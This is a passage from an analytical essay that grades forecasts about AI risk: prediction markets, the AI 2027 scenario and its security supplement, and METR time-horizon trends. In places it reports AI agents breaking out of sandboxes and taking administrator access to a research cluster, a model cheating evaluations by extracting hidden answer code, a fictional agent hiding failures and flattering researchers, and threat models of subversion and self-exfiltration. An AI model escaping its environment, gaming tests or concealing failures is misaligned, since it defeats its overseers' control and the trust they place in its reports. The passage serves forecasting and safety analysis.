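Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports on another survey, in which researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

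### What thin crowds and far deadlines do to the odds

Traders in a busy market profit by correcting mistakes, but a mistake can last for months when there are few traders. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* found Manifold traders giving a 56% chance to an AI disaster that kills at least 10,000 people before 2029, but 55% to one that kills at least 1,000. The second probability can't be lower than the first, because every disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000. Each market had fewer than 15 traders, and none of them had corrected the mistake, even though it offered an easy profit.

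The 2026 markets have a less obvious version of the problem. Nearly any incident that cost a company $1 billion through its own agent would also count as a $100 million loss of control. Traders put the odds at 21% for the larger loss and 25% for the smaller one. Together, those odds imply that if the smaller loss happened, there was about an 84% chance that it would be ten times as large and fall on a big company that had deployed the agent itself, which is implausibly high. Total trading in the $1 billion market was 921 units of play money, less than the 1,000 that Manifold gives a new user, so one newcomer could have moved the odds a long way.

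Averages from markets with few traders can be worse still. Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage...*, on how much harm an AI would do in any three days up to 2027, had three traders. They put 64% on the lowest range, under 100 deaths or $100 million, but the expected value was 142,000 deaths or $142 billion. At least 136,000 of those deaths, or $136 billion, came from the 5% on the highest range, which has no upper limit, so the average is alarming but almost meaningless.

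Distant deadlines also distort market prices. Money in a market that closes in 2045 is stuck for years, so a trader who thinks 60% is badly wrong has little reason to correct it. The incentive is even weaker for human extinction, because nobody can collect on a correct "yes". *Probability of AI-caused disaster* suggests this as one reason why two Manifold markets on extinction by 2030 were at 13% and 5%. The 13% market was designed to cancel all bets before the deadline, so traders could profit from a rise in the odds without extinction occurring.

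Metaculus users don't tie up any money, which removes that problem. But their forecasts can go stale, since nobody has to return to a question after their first forecast. If a median hasn't moved for a year, forecasters may still hold the same view, or few of them may have revisited the question.

### Right about disasters, late on break-ins?

Crowds appear to have judged disasters well and been slow to expect break-ins, but that conclusion may not hold. The main questions with some kind of result are below.

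| Event | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billion-dollar infrastructure disaster before 2025 | 1% | no | almost none |
| Major cyberattack using a language model before 2025 | 0.4% | no | almost none |
| State-attributed AI attack on infrastructure before July 2026 | 4% | no | almost none |
| Independent break-in before 2025 | 5% | no | almost none |
| Access to systems outside the AI's designated environment | median June 2029 | happened by July 2026, going by the title | too late |
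| Significant harm using an Auto-GPT-style agent | median May 2024 | unresolved in November 2025 | too early |
| Toews's safety incident in 2025 | 40% | no | somewhat too high |

The first half of the pattern is based on three questions about cyberattacks. Together with the break-in question for 2024, their average Brier score is about 0.001. That is excellent, but forecasting 0% every time would have scored even better. Two of the three questions also covered the same period, when agents were much weaker than they are now.

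The second half is based on one question. The other forecasts about agents escaping control mostly erred in the opposite direction, if they erred at all. Traders gave nearly even odds to a misaligned-agent incident in 2025, and a 12% chance to self-spreading AI malware in the last month of 2024. A fairer summary is that forecasters expected agents to misbehave eventually but had little idea when.

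The platforms' good record on disasters does not show whether the higher odds they now give are accurate. The 25% forecasts for 2026 will probably resolve "no" on 31 December, but a single "no" is the likely result at those odds and would be little evidence either way. The 80% forecast for a deadly or billion-dollar malfunction runs for another five years.

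## The AI 2027 scenario, graded

A written scenario links many events into a story in which each one makes the next more likely, whereas a question on a forecasting platform covers a single event. The best-known scenario about AI agents is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher.

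AI 2027 follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In mid-2025 the first agents for the general public are clumsy. By early 2026 agents speed up OpenBrain's work on algorithms by 50%. China's government starts to take over the country's AI research in mid-2026, and in February 2027 its spies steal OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2. In March OpenBrain has an AI that outperforms every human programmer, and during 2027 AI systems overtake people at all tasks. The scenario has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which it slows down.

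AI 2027 was written one period at a time, each describing what seemed the most plausible next step, then scrapped and written again. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

### A scenario faster than its authors' medians

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the mode, the single year its authors thought most likely for the arrival of superhuman AI, but many readers took it as a prediction that superhuman AI would arrive then. A median can fall much later than a mode if the possible dates stretch far into the future. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work was 2028, and Eli Lifland's was 2031.

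The scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, Lifland explained in the AXRP podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Kokotajlo pushed his median back by a year before publication. The writers considered shifting the whole story by a year, but decided against it because the extra work would not change its implications.

AI 2027 describes faster progress than its authors expected. Lifland's median for an AI that outperforms the best programmers was 2030. The scenario has one in March 2027, 23 months after publication, while mid-2030 is about 62 months after. His median therefore implies progress at about 37% of the scenario's speed (23/62), so progress at 65% would still be much faster than he expected.

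By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. Newspapers including The Guardian reported that the authors had delayed their prediction, but they compared the old mode with newer medians or with the output of a new model.

AI 2027 makes too many specific claims to be graded as simply right or wrong. If it made twenty independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being true, the chance of all twenty being true would be about 1%. Lifland said the aim was to write the most plausible story possible at that level of detail, even though particular details were unlikely. A grader therefore has to ask how far events have moved through the scenario and how many of its predictions so far were right.

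### How the pace multiplier works

The authors answer the first of these with a pace multiplier, the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario. A multiplier of 1 means reality is on schedule, and 0.5 means progress is half as fast as in the scenario.

OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when AI 2027 came out. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June 2025, two to three months later. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, so its valuation grew at between a third and a half of the predicted pace. The AI 2027 team put the figure at 44%.

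Another way to grade the scenario is to compare predicted and actual progress by a fixed date. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real coding problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or 19% of the predicted gain.

The overall result depends heavily on how the grader combines the multipliers. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which the AI Futures Project published in February 2026, gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84% across 15 individual predictions. But seven of the 15 are about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Averaging first within each category and then across categories gave between 58% and 66%. The AI Futures Project reported the overall pace as roughly 65%.

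Suppose, for example, that the seven computing predictions are all exactly on pace and the other eight, two in each of four categories, are all at 55%.

- Averaging the predictions gives (7 × 1.00 + 8 × 0.55) / 15 = 0.76.
- Averaging the categories gives (1.00 + 4 × 0.55) / 5 = 0.64.

The authors preferred the second method, which gave them the lower grade. Their reason is a good one: they are fairly sure how much computing power companies will have, and much less sure what AI will be able to do with it.

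The grades also depend on the starting point. The lowest multiplier, about 17%, was for how much AI speeds up research on AI software. The scenario's writers had come to believe that AI 2027 overestimated this speed-up at the time of publication. METR had run a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer on tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. Suppose a scenario predicts that the speed-up will rise from 10% to 30%, but the actual speed-up rises from zero to 15%. Measured from the scenario's starting point, progress was 5 points out of 20, or a quarter of the predicted pace. Measured from the true starting point, it was three-quarters. The low grade shows that AI was helping researchers less than the scenario assumed, but not that the help was growing at a sixth of the expected rate.

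METR's time horizon raises a similar problem. The 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a trajectory from the authors' 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the published scenario, which they had drawn wrongly. The 1.04 figure is a fair grade for the model, but 0.66 is the fairer grade for the scenario because readers in April 2025 saw the curve.

The scenario's "takeoff", from fully automated coding to superintelligence, lasts all of 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, 32 to 51 months after publication. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the estimate later, to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

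### From behind schedule to ahead of it

By April 2026, the forecasts were moving back toward earlier dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that coding agents had improved faster than expected. Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The update defines automated coding as the point when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

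In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the overall grade to between 70% and 90%, depending on the measures and the averaging method. Kokotajlo used about 75% as a single figure. However, the update also dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the bad miss on SWE-bench, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. It also began to grade the speed-up from public models and from internal models separately. It makes sense for a progress check to use recent data, but some of the rise from 65% may come from these changes to the list.

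The largest change came in November. Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help, a level that the scenario reaches five months later. Covering 24 months of the scenario in 19 would be a pace multiplier of about 1.3.

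On this measure, the scenario had gone from its worst grade to its best in nine months. Some of that change must be real, because coding agents improved enormously over the period, but some probably comes from better evidence, since the February grade relied on the authors' own guess.

The estimate is also uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. If the true acceleration is 1.3 times, the bottom of METR's range, the lead disappears. In the scenario's early 2026, AI makes algorithmic work 50% faster, and algorithms account for about half of all progress, so overall progress is about 25% faster. Anthropic in October 2026 would then be roughly where OpenBrain was at the start of the year.

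If METR's central estimate is right, AI 2027's authors also made a more recent forecasting error. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration this large by November. They now all expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They pushed their forecast dates back throughout 2025, when progress seemed slow, and then moved them much earlier. It is too early to say whether they should have kept their original dates.

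### Hits and misses

| Subject | In the scenario | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents as personal assistants | on sale in mid-2025, not widely used | ChatGPT agent launched in July 2025 and struggled to win users | right |
| Coding agents | make large changes alone, save hours or days | Claude Code was earning over $500 million a year by September 2025 | right |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | too high |
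| Top company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion | slightly too low |
| The same, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion | much too low |
| Leader's head start on US rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months | too long |
| China's lag behind the US | about six months | about four months | roughly right |
| China starts to nationalise AI research | mid-2026 | no sign of it by August 2026 | wrong |

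The predictions about agents in 2025 were the most accurate in AI 2027, but they were also among the easiest to make, because OpenAI had already released an agent called Operator and the predictions looked only a few months ahead. AI 2027 described agents that were impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. In February 2026 its authors judged this broadly accurate, and thought that coding agents might have been slightly more reliable than they had expected. The scenario was wrong that programmers would do an especially large share of their work with coding agents through chat programs such as Slack and Teams.

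The revenue forecast was too low, even though many people considered the scenario wildly aggressive. The September 2026 comparison comes from Todd (2026), *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and the $65 billion is Anthropic's revenue. OpenAI led when the authors graded 2025, so the scenario was right not to identify the top company with a particular firm. But it gave that company a comfortable lead, which no company has had.

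The missed prediction about China is only one row in the table, but later events in the scenario depend partly on it. In the scenario, Chinese leaders commit to an all-out race, gather their researchers in one secure zone and then steal Agent-2. The theft leads the American government to get involved in OpenBrain's security and makes everyone less willing to slow down. Without such a race, the events of 2027 lose one of their main causes, even if the technology arrives on time.

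The authors called their prediction about public concern their biggest error. AI 2027 predicted that many more people would name AI as an important issue in a particular survey, but the survey showed no progress toward that. The authors suspect they chose a poor measure, since AI seems far more prominent than it was a year ago. That may be true, but participants in the AI Digest survey made the same mistake.

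### The security supplement

Most of the scenario's numbers about dangerous agents are in a separate document, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025). It uses four terms:

- The *hacking horizon* is the length of hacking task on which an AI succeeds half the time, measured by how long a team of five top professionals would need. The AI must cost no more than the people would.
- *Partial subversion* means that an AI controls enough of its developer's computers to run work that nobody monitors.
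- *Full subversion* means that it controls a whole cluster, including the power controls, so that people can shut it down only by physically changing the machines.
- *Self-exfiltration* covers copying to any storage outside the intended location.

These are the forecasts for OpenBrain's best internal model:

| | December 2024 | December 2025 | December 2026 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
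| Cybench score | 40% | 80% | 100% | – |
| Hacking horizon | 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 5 hours | 200,000 hours |
| Partial subversion succeeds | under 1% | under 1% | 1% | 80% |
| Full subversion succeeds | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | 50% |
| Self-exfiltration succeeds | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | 30% |

The first two rows are close to being one prediction, because Dean calculated the five-hour hacking horizon from a Cybench score of 100%. A model with that score would solve even the hardest Cybench task, which took the fastest human team 25 hours. Dean divided the 25 hours by five because competition organisers choose problems that somebody can solve, and Dean assumed that a team would have to try about five approaches to a typical real problem before one worked.

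The Cybench forecast for December 2025 was almost exact, at 80% against an actual 82%. Dean was forecasting the score of the best internal model, with up to ten attempts at each answer, whereas the 82% was for a model Anthropic had released. The best unreleased model may have scored higher, in which case the forecast was a little low.

The AISI test of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 gives a very rough check on the hacking horizon. The simulated attack would take one person 20 hours, or five people four hours if they could split the work perfectly. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, and Dean's definition requires half, so its horizon on this exercise was somewhat under four hours. A steady rise from 50 minutes to five hours over 2026 would have reached about an hour and a half by April. This is one simulated exercise, but it suggests that the forecast for hacking was too slow.

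### Why breaking out is not the same as copying itself

The break-ins of 2026 do not refute the forecast that self-exfiltration would almost never succeed. An agent's commands run in the sandbox, while the model's weights, the huge file of numbers that training produces, usually sit on other servers. An agent that breaks out of the sandbox can therefore send commands to more computers without having moved its weights.

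To copy itself, the agent would also have to get into the servers that hold its weights and send the file out without being stopped. Dean expected a leading model's weights to be about 8 terabytes by December 2026. Companies can protect a file that large by limiting outgoing data, while the text of a hacking attack is tiny by comparison. No public account of the 2026 incidents describes an agent moving its weights this way.

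That doesn't make the forecast a success, because the percentages are the chances that an attempt would succeed, given the model's abilities and the security around it. If no agent seriously tries to copy itself, a year without a copy is almost no evidence for or against the 1% figure. Dean also assumed that by the end of 2026 OpenBrain's security would be good enough to stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. In August the authors doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI had reached that level, because neither was secure against its own agents, though they thought protection of the weights alone might be better. With weaker security, the chance of a successful copy should be higher than in the forecast.

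Partial subversion is harder to rule out, because the Hugging Face agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Dean's document defines the term inconsistently: the summary requires only that people be "unwitting" while the AI runs unmonitored work, but the main text requires that they be unable to regain control without shutting down the computers entirely. The case doesn't meet the stricter definition, because OpenAI stopped its agents once it knew about them. A grader applying the looser definition would need to know whether the agents used the cluster for their own work. An event forecast at 1% may therefore have come close to happening five months before the end of the year.

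### Polls of ten and 27 people

Some of the supplement's numbers come from polls at two security workshops. In the first poll, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal the weights of a leading American model before 2030. Ten people took part in the second, in January 2025. They estimated that an AI would need a hacking horizon of about 271 days to take control of its own server in a well-defended data centre, and 303 days to copy itself out. Dean rounded both to about a year, or 3,000 working hours. In the scenario, OpenBrain reaches that level around October 2027.

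Polls this small can show that a worry is common among the participants, but they can't support a figure like 303 days. One unusual guess can move an average of ten a long way, and nobody has seen such an escape to base a guess on. Dean also adjusted the poll results to fit the story in at least two places. For example, the ten participants gave a 41.5% chance that one of the largest planned American data centres would have protection against top-priority state attacks before 2028. The scenario puts this at about the end of 2027 because the government gets involved early in the story. This is a reasonable way to write a consistent scenario, but it means the polls provide less outside support than they appear to.

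### The end of extreme behaviour

AI 2027 was too optimistic in predicting that, by late 2025, chatbots and agents in ordinary use would no longer cause "incidents so extreme as in 2023–2024". Its examples of those incidents were Google's Gemini telling a user to die and the hostile behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney.

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. The AI Futures Project accepts that this was as extreme as the earlier incidents, but calls it only a "potential" counterexample. The original scenario included a footnote limiting the prediction to behaviour that users did not encourage. Users encouraged some of Grok's behaviour but not all of it, and Grok was in ordinary public use, so an outside grader could fairly count the prediction as a miss.

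AI 2027 also says little about agents doing serious damage outside their companies in 2026. Agent-1 flatters researchers and, in a few staged demonstrations, hides evidence that it failed at a task. No agent in the story's account of 2026 breaks into a stranger's computers during a test. Readers who used the scenario to plan for that year would have worried about Chinese spies and had no warning of the kind of incident that happened.

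### Did the risks arrive before the capabilities?

An independent tracker follows 53 predictions from the scenario. One person in Germany runs it, using AI agents to gather the evidence. Its assessment after the release of Mythos Preview listed 14 predictions as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule, ten as on track, four as behind, 13 as emerging and nine as not yet testable. The first three groups total 27, or 51%. According to the tracker's creator, most capability predictions were late while predictions about safety, security and government were on time or early, so the risks were arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them.

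The counts offer little support for this. Only three predictions were ahead of schedule, so at most three risks can have arrived early. Only four were behind, so if most capability predictions were late, there were at most seven of them, unless the creator also counted some marked "emerging" as late. The grading also has no category for wrong predictions, so a failed one can stay "behind" or "emerging" indefinitely.

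In the main example, Mythos Preview found thousands of software flaws in April 2026. "AI 2027" gives Agent-2 comparable hacking skills in early 2027, so this came nine or ten months early. But finding flaws is a capability that becomes a risk when somebody uses it to attack, and the known effects of Mythos Preview's work were mostly good. Other predictions about security and government were late or wrong, including that China would nationalise its AI research and that American models would be better protected.

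The break-ins that became public from July onwards fit the pattern well, because the scenario had nothing so serious in 2026, but METR's November estimate does not, because it puts the most important capability in the scenario ahead of schedule too. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that skill at hacking, and agents that used it on real companies without permission, came earlier than in the scenario, while AI was still behind on ordinary coding benchmarks.

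### Self-grading and outside grading

Some outside graders scored AI 2027 more generously than the AI Futures Project did, even though the project has a reason to favor itself, since its influence depends partly on its record. *Checking in on AI-2027*, which covers the period to the end of September 2025, found reality only about a month behind the scenario. Losing one month in the first six means progress at roughly 80% of the predicted pace, well above the 65% that the project gave itself in February. The review also counted every prediction for August 2025 as essentially fulfilled by the end of September, but no model had reached the predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified even by the end of December.

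Other outside verdicts depend on the authors' own work. Todd calls the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts, citing their estimate of 70 to 90% as part of the evidence. The tracker's creator also checks its verdicts against their grades. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, puts reality several months ahead of the scenario, but he and the authors both rely on METR. Counting these as separate confirmations would exaggerate the evidence.

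The most useful outside criticism came from a sceptical reader of the February grading, who argued that the 65% mostly reflected benchmarks and data centres, while AI speeding up its own development, which drives the scenario's story, had scored only 17%. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the low score came mainly from their revised starting point, and that revenue, which is closely tied to real usefulness, was ahead. They were right about the starting point, and METR's later estimate supports their case. But the critic was right that the average can be high even when the most important part is far behind.

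Using the scenario's record up to 2026 to judge its account of 2027 raises a deeper difficulty. AI 2027 describes its first two years as largely straight-line extrapolation, with sharply greater uncertainty after that. By its estimate, the final leap past human ability could plausibly take five times as long, or a fifth of the time. As with the AI Digest survey, good grades for the early years fit both fast and gradual views of what follows. A measured acceleration caused by AI itself would favour the scenario's fast view, so much depends on estimating that acceleration, but the best evidence on it is secret.

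### Two earlier essays

Kokotajlo had tried the same method in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, in an essay called "What 2026 Looks Like". Its record on agents is very good. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), he describes predicting that by 2025 agents would be able to use a computer, browse the internet, run for long periods and chat with people. He also expected developers to focus less on making models bigger and more on organising them into "bureaucracies", in which several models call on each other and check each other's work. Developers now call these agent frameworks. For 2026, he predicted that the age of the AI assistant would finally begin.

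He was wrong about how developers would get there. They trained language models on coding, mathematics and web-research problems, whereas he had expected them to use games, particularly Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. He had also overlooked how much it would cost to have a model watch a video game, and how little a company would earn from it.

The essay makes one good prediction about the study of misbehaviour. Kokotajlo wrote that safety researchers would build situations in which an AI seemed to gain by treachery, and that people would argue about what the confusing results meant. Collier agrees that this happened a lot in 2025.

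This record deserves some weight, because few people in 2021 were describing agents. But the essay gave no probabilities for these events, Kokotajlo was grading himself in a friendly interview, and he says he was partly lucky with the exact years. Asked how much his record should count, he answered "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". He also points out that the essay covered the steps from programs that predict text to agents, while *AI 2027* has to get several further steps right, including a dramatic speedup in research.

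"Situational Awareness", which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, presents its predictions as an argument rather than a story. A scorecard made two years later graded three of its main claims as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. Two of these eight claims concern agents. The claim that models would outpace college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 was on track, partly because of agents' coding results. The claim that AI would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 was still open, because no agent had shown it could carry out a whole research project alone.

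METR's November estimate makes that second claim look more likely than it did in June, though speeding up researchers is still different from replacing them. Like the *AI 2027* tracker, the scorecard relied heavily on an AI, in this case Claude, to gather evidence, and its maker warned that the most concrete claims are the easiest to grade. The scorecard's main verdicts cover capabilities, computing power, investment, competition and government, and none concerns an agent acting against its developer's wishes.

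## Extrapolating trends in what agents can do

The first two years of AI 2027 were mostly extrapolation with a story built around it. Many forecasters extrapolate without a story. They fit a growth rate to past results, assume it will hold, and calculate when the trend will reach a level they care about. Anyone can check the arithmetic, and in the 2022 tournament even the median of all the forecasts did not beat a simple trend rule. For agents since early 2025, though, the method has mostly produced forecasts that were too low.

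### From a growth rate to a date

If a quantity starts at h₀ and doubles every d months, its value after t months is

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

Turned round, the formula gives the time needed to reach a target H:

t = d × log₂(H/h₀)

The logarithm counts the doublings, and d is how long each one takes.

METR published its first time-horizon data in March 2025. The 50% horizon was doubling every 212 days, according to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, had a horizon of about 55 minutes on METR's original tasks, as quoted in *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). METR wanted to know when agents would reach 167 hours, a month of full-time human work, partly because new employees start to become useful after about that long. Going from 55 minutes to 167 hours is a 182-fold increase, or about 7.5 doublings. At 212 days each, those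 take about 1,590 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release, until early July 2029. Kwa and colleagues also arrived at mid-2029.

An error in the starting value has little effect on the predicted date. If the true horizon was half the measured one, the date slips by one doubling, or seven months. An error in the doubling time matters more because it is repeated over 7.5 doublings. A revised version of the METR paper gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. From the same starting point, the ends of that interval give predicted dates of July 2028 and January 2030.

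The formula doesn't explain why growth should be exponential. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates play no part in calculating the horizons, so the steady growth is purely an observed pattern. METR tried a straight line and a hyperbola, but an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better. METR rejected an S-shaped curve because it had seen no sign of growth slowing. That is a fair reason for choosing a curve, but the trend could still change next year. Kwa and colleagues thought training models specifically as agents, or using AI to do AI research, could speed up the trend, while limits on computing power could slow it.

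New training methods have changed the pace of progress before. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

### What METR measured in 2026

Kwa and colleagues also fitted a line to the 2024 models alone and got a doubling time of 143 days. They had little confidence in such recent trends because the trends were based on so few models. The table extends both trends from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of 55 minutes and compares them with METR's later measurements.

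| Model | Released | Doubling every 212 days | Doubling every 143 days | Measured | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 2.2 hours | 3.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 20.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 2.8 hours | 4.9 hours | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 4.5 hours | 9.7 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 |

The error bars are very wide, but the long-run trend still falls below them for both 2026 models. The faster trend did much better, narrowly missing the error bars only for Opus 4.6. So the forecaster's main decision was which years to fit, and the data available in March 2025 were not enough to settle it.

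The GPT-5.6 Sol figure also depends on how METR scores cheating. METR (2026) caught the model exploiting bugs in the tests, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The figure is 11.3 hours if those attempts count as failures, which is METR's usual rule, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

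The shortage of long tasks in the suite is part of the problem. Cotra counted only 19 that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, but only four reliably. Nguyen and Fithian add that 29% of METR's 228 tasks have no valid human timing, so METR used a time given by an expert instead. With data like this, METR can tell that a model has beaten the old trend but not by how much.

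The 80% horizon avoids some of this trouble because it is still short enough to measure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes. At the original doubling time of 213 days, the horizon should have reached about 75 minutes by April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of that model, which implies a doubling roughly every four months. The 2026 measurements use a larger set of tasks than the original, which may explain a little of the gap.

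METR's November update used longer tasks. Faisal, citing The Information, reports a doubling time of 3.6 months and says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Going from a week of work (40 hours) to a month (167 hours) takes two more doublings, so this trend would reach a month in mid-2027, two years earlier than the original estimate.

However, that would be a month of the kind of work METR can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems with automatic checks, but training it this way to choose a good research direction is much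 harder. A trend fitted to tasks that can be checked automatically may not hold for tasks that are hard to check this way.

### Predicting benchmark scores a year ahead

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues published *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, one of the most careful trend forecasts for agents. They first fitted a straight line to the best models' ratings over time on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating those ratings to scores on each benchmark, since a score can't pass 100%.

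They chose this method after testing six methods on 38 older models, each time fitting to earlier models and predicting the scores of later ones. The chosen method's typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from release dates. One alternative did slightly better, at 8.2, but it needed benchmark results that are often missing for new models. These tests were easier than the real forecast because some covered only two months and the benchmarks were mostly questions with short answers rather than agent tasks.

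Pimpale and colleagues gave two forecasts each for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. The lower one assumed their own simple scaffold, and the higher one assumed the best published scaffolds. For RE-Bench, they had data only from agents that METR had not tried hard to optimise. The table shows the higher forecasts where they exist, beside the medians from the AI Digest survey.

| Benchmark | Trend forecast for January 2026 | Survey median | Best result by end of 2025 |
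|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The trend and survey forecasts had nearly the same errors on the two percentage benchmarks, which suggests that many respondents were extrapolating too. On RE-Bench, the respondents did far better than the trend. The paper had warned that its forecasts might be too low because they left out reasoning models, which do better when they use more computing power on each answer. This omission probably explains much of the error in the two low forecasts. Better scaffolds added 33 points to the SWE-bench forecast but only 11 to the Cybench forecast, because developers had put far less effort into Cybench. That left more room for improvement on Cybench, which a trend fitted to past scores could not include, and this may also help explain why the Cybench forecast was low.

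The lower forecasts, 54% for SWE-bench Verified and 55% for Cybench, are harder to grade because a fair test would require running the 2026 models on the same simple scaffold.

The paper also gave a central date of December 2026 for a RE-Bench score of 1, which was about a year too late. Its 95% interval, from August 2025 to May 2033, contained the true date but was so wide that almost any date would have counted as a success.

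### Adding judgement to a trend

Forecasters tend to make only small corrections to a trend, as Cotra's January 2026 forecast shows. Time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised the median to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster. The adjustment was in the right direction, but within weeks Opus 4.6 had covered more than half the distance to 24 hours.

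In March Cotra guessed that the true figure at the end of the year would be over 100 hours. If METR's November result of about 40 hours is comparable, the January median was too low by about three-quarters of a doubling, and the March guess was too high by more than one doubling. The revision would then have made the forecast less accurate, though the year isn't over and the tasks have changed.

Cotra also doubted that the time horizon would remain meaningful for tasks this long. Five people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but a month-long software project mostly consists of smaller pieces. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks and divide larger projects among themselves, their time horizon might rise sharply even if no single agent improved much. Cotra expected this to work only partly, because dividing a project well can itself take weeks.

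The January forecasts also covered ten concrete tasks. Cotra gave five of them about an 80% chance of being within AI's reach by the end of 2026, and five harder ones about 20%. This was how they stood in mid-August:

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status | Harder task (20%) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | done | publishable paper from scratch | arguably done |
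| Video games | play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | done | match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | not done |
| Game design | simple two-hour visual novel | probably done | excellent ten-hour text adventure | not done |
| Video | coherent four-minute film | close | festival-quality short film | not done |
| Event planning | child's birthday party | unclear | wedding for 100 guests | not close |

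Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than expected, with mathematics well ahead and event planning and video roughly on schedule. The probabilities still look reasonable, because they imply that four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones will be done by the end of December, and the count as of August could easily end the year at those totals.

The verdicts are tentative because Cotra graded the forecasts personally and relied heavily on two AI models to look for evidence. Cotra also noted that tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI. The slow progress on wedding planning, which takes months of dealing with caterers and relatives, fits METR's finding about judgement.

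By November there was a more dramatic trend to extrapolate. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote that if the acceleration METR had found at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. METR's original doubling time rested on six years of models, whereas the acceleration, as Mowshowitz summarises it, comes from comparing progress since October 2025 with the preceding year and a half. Comparing two periods is enough to show that growth has sped up, but it provides very little evidence about whether growth will keep speeding up.

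### Hacking skill and the Hugging Face break-in

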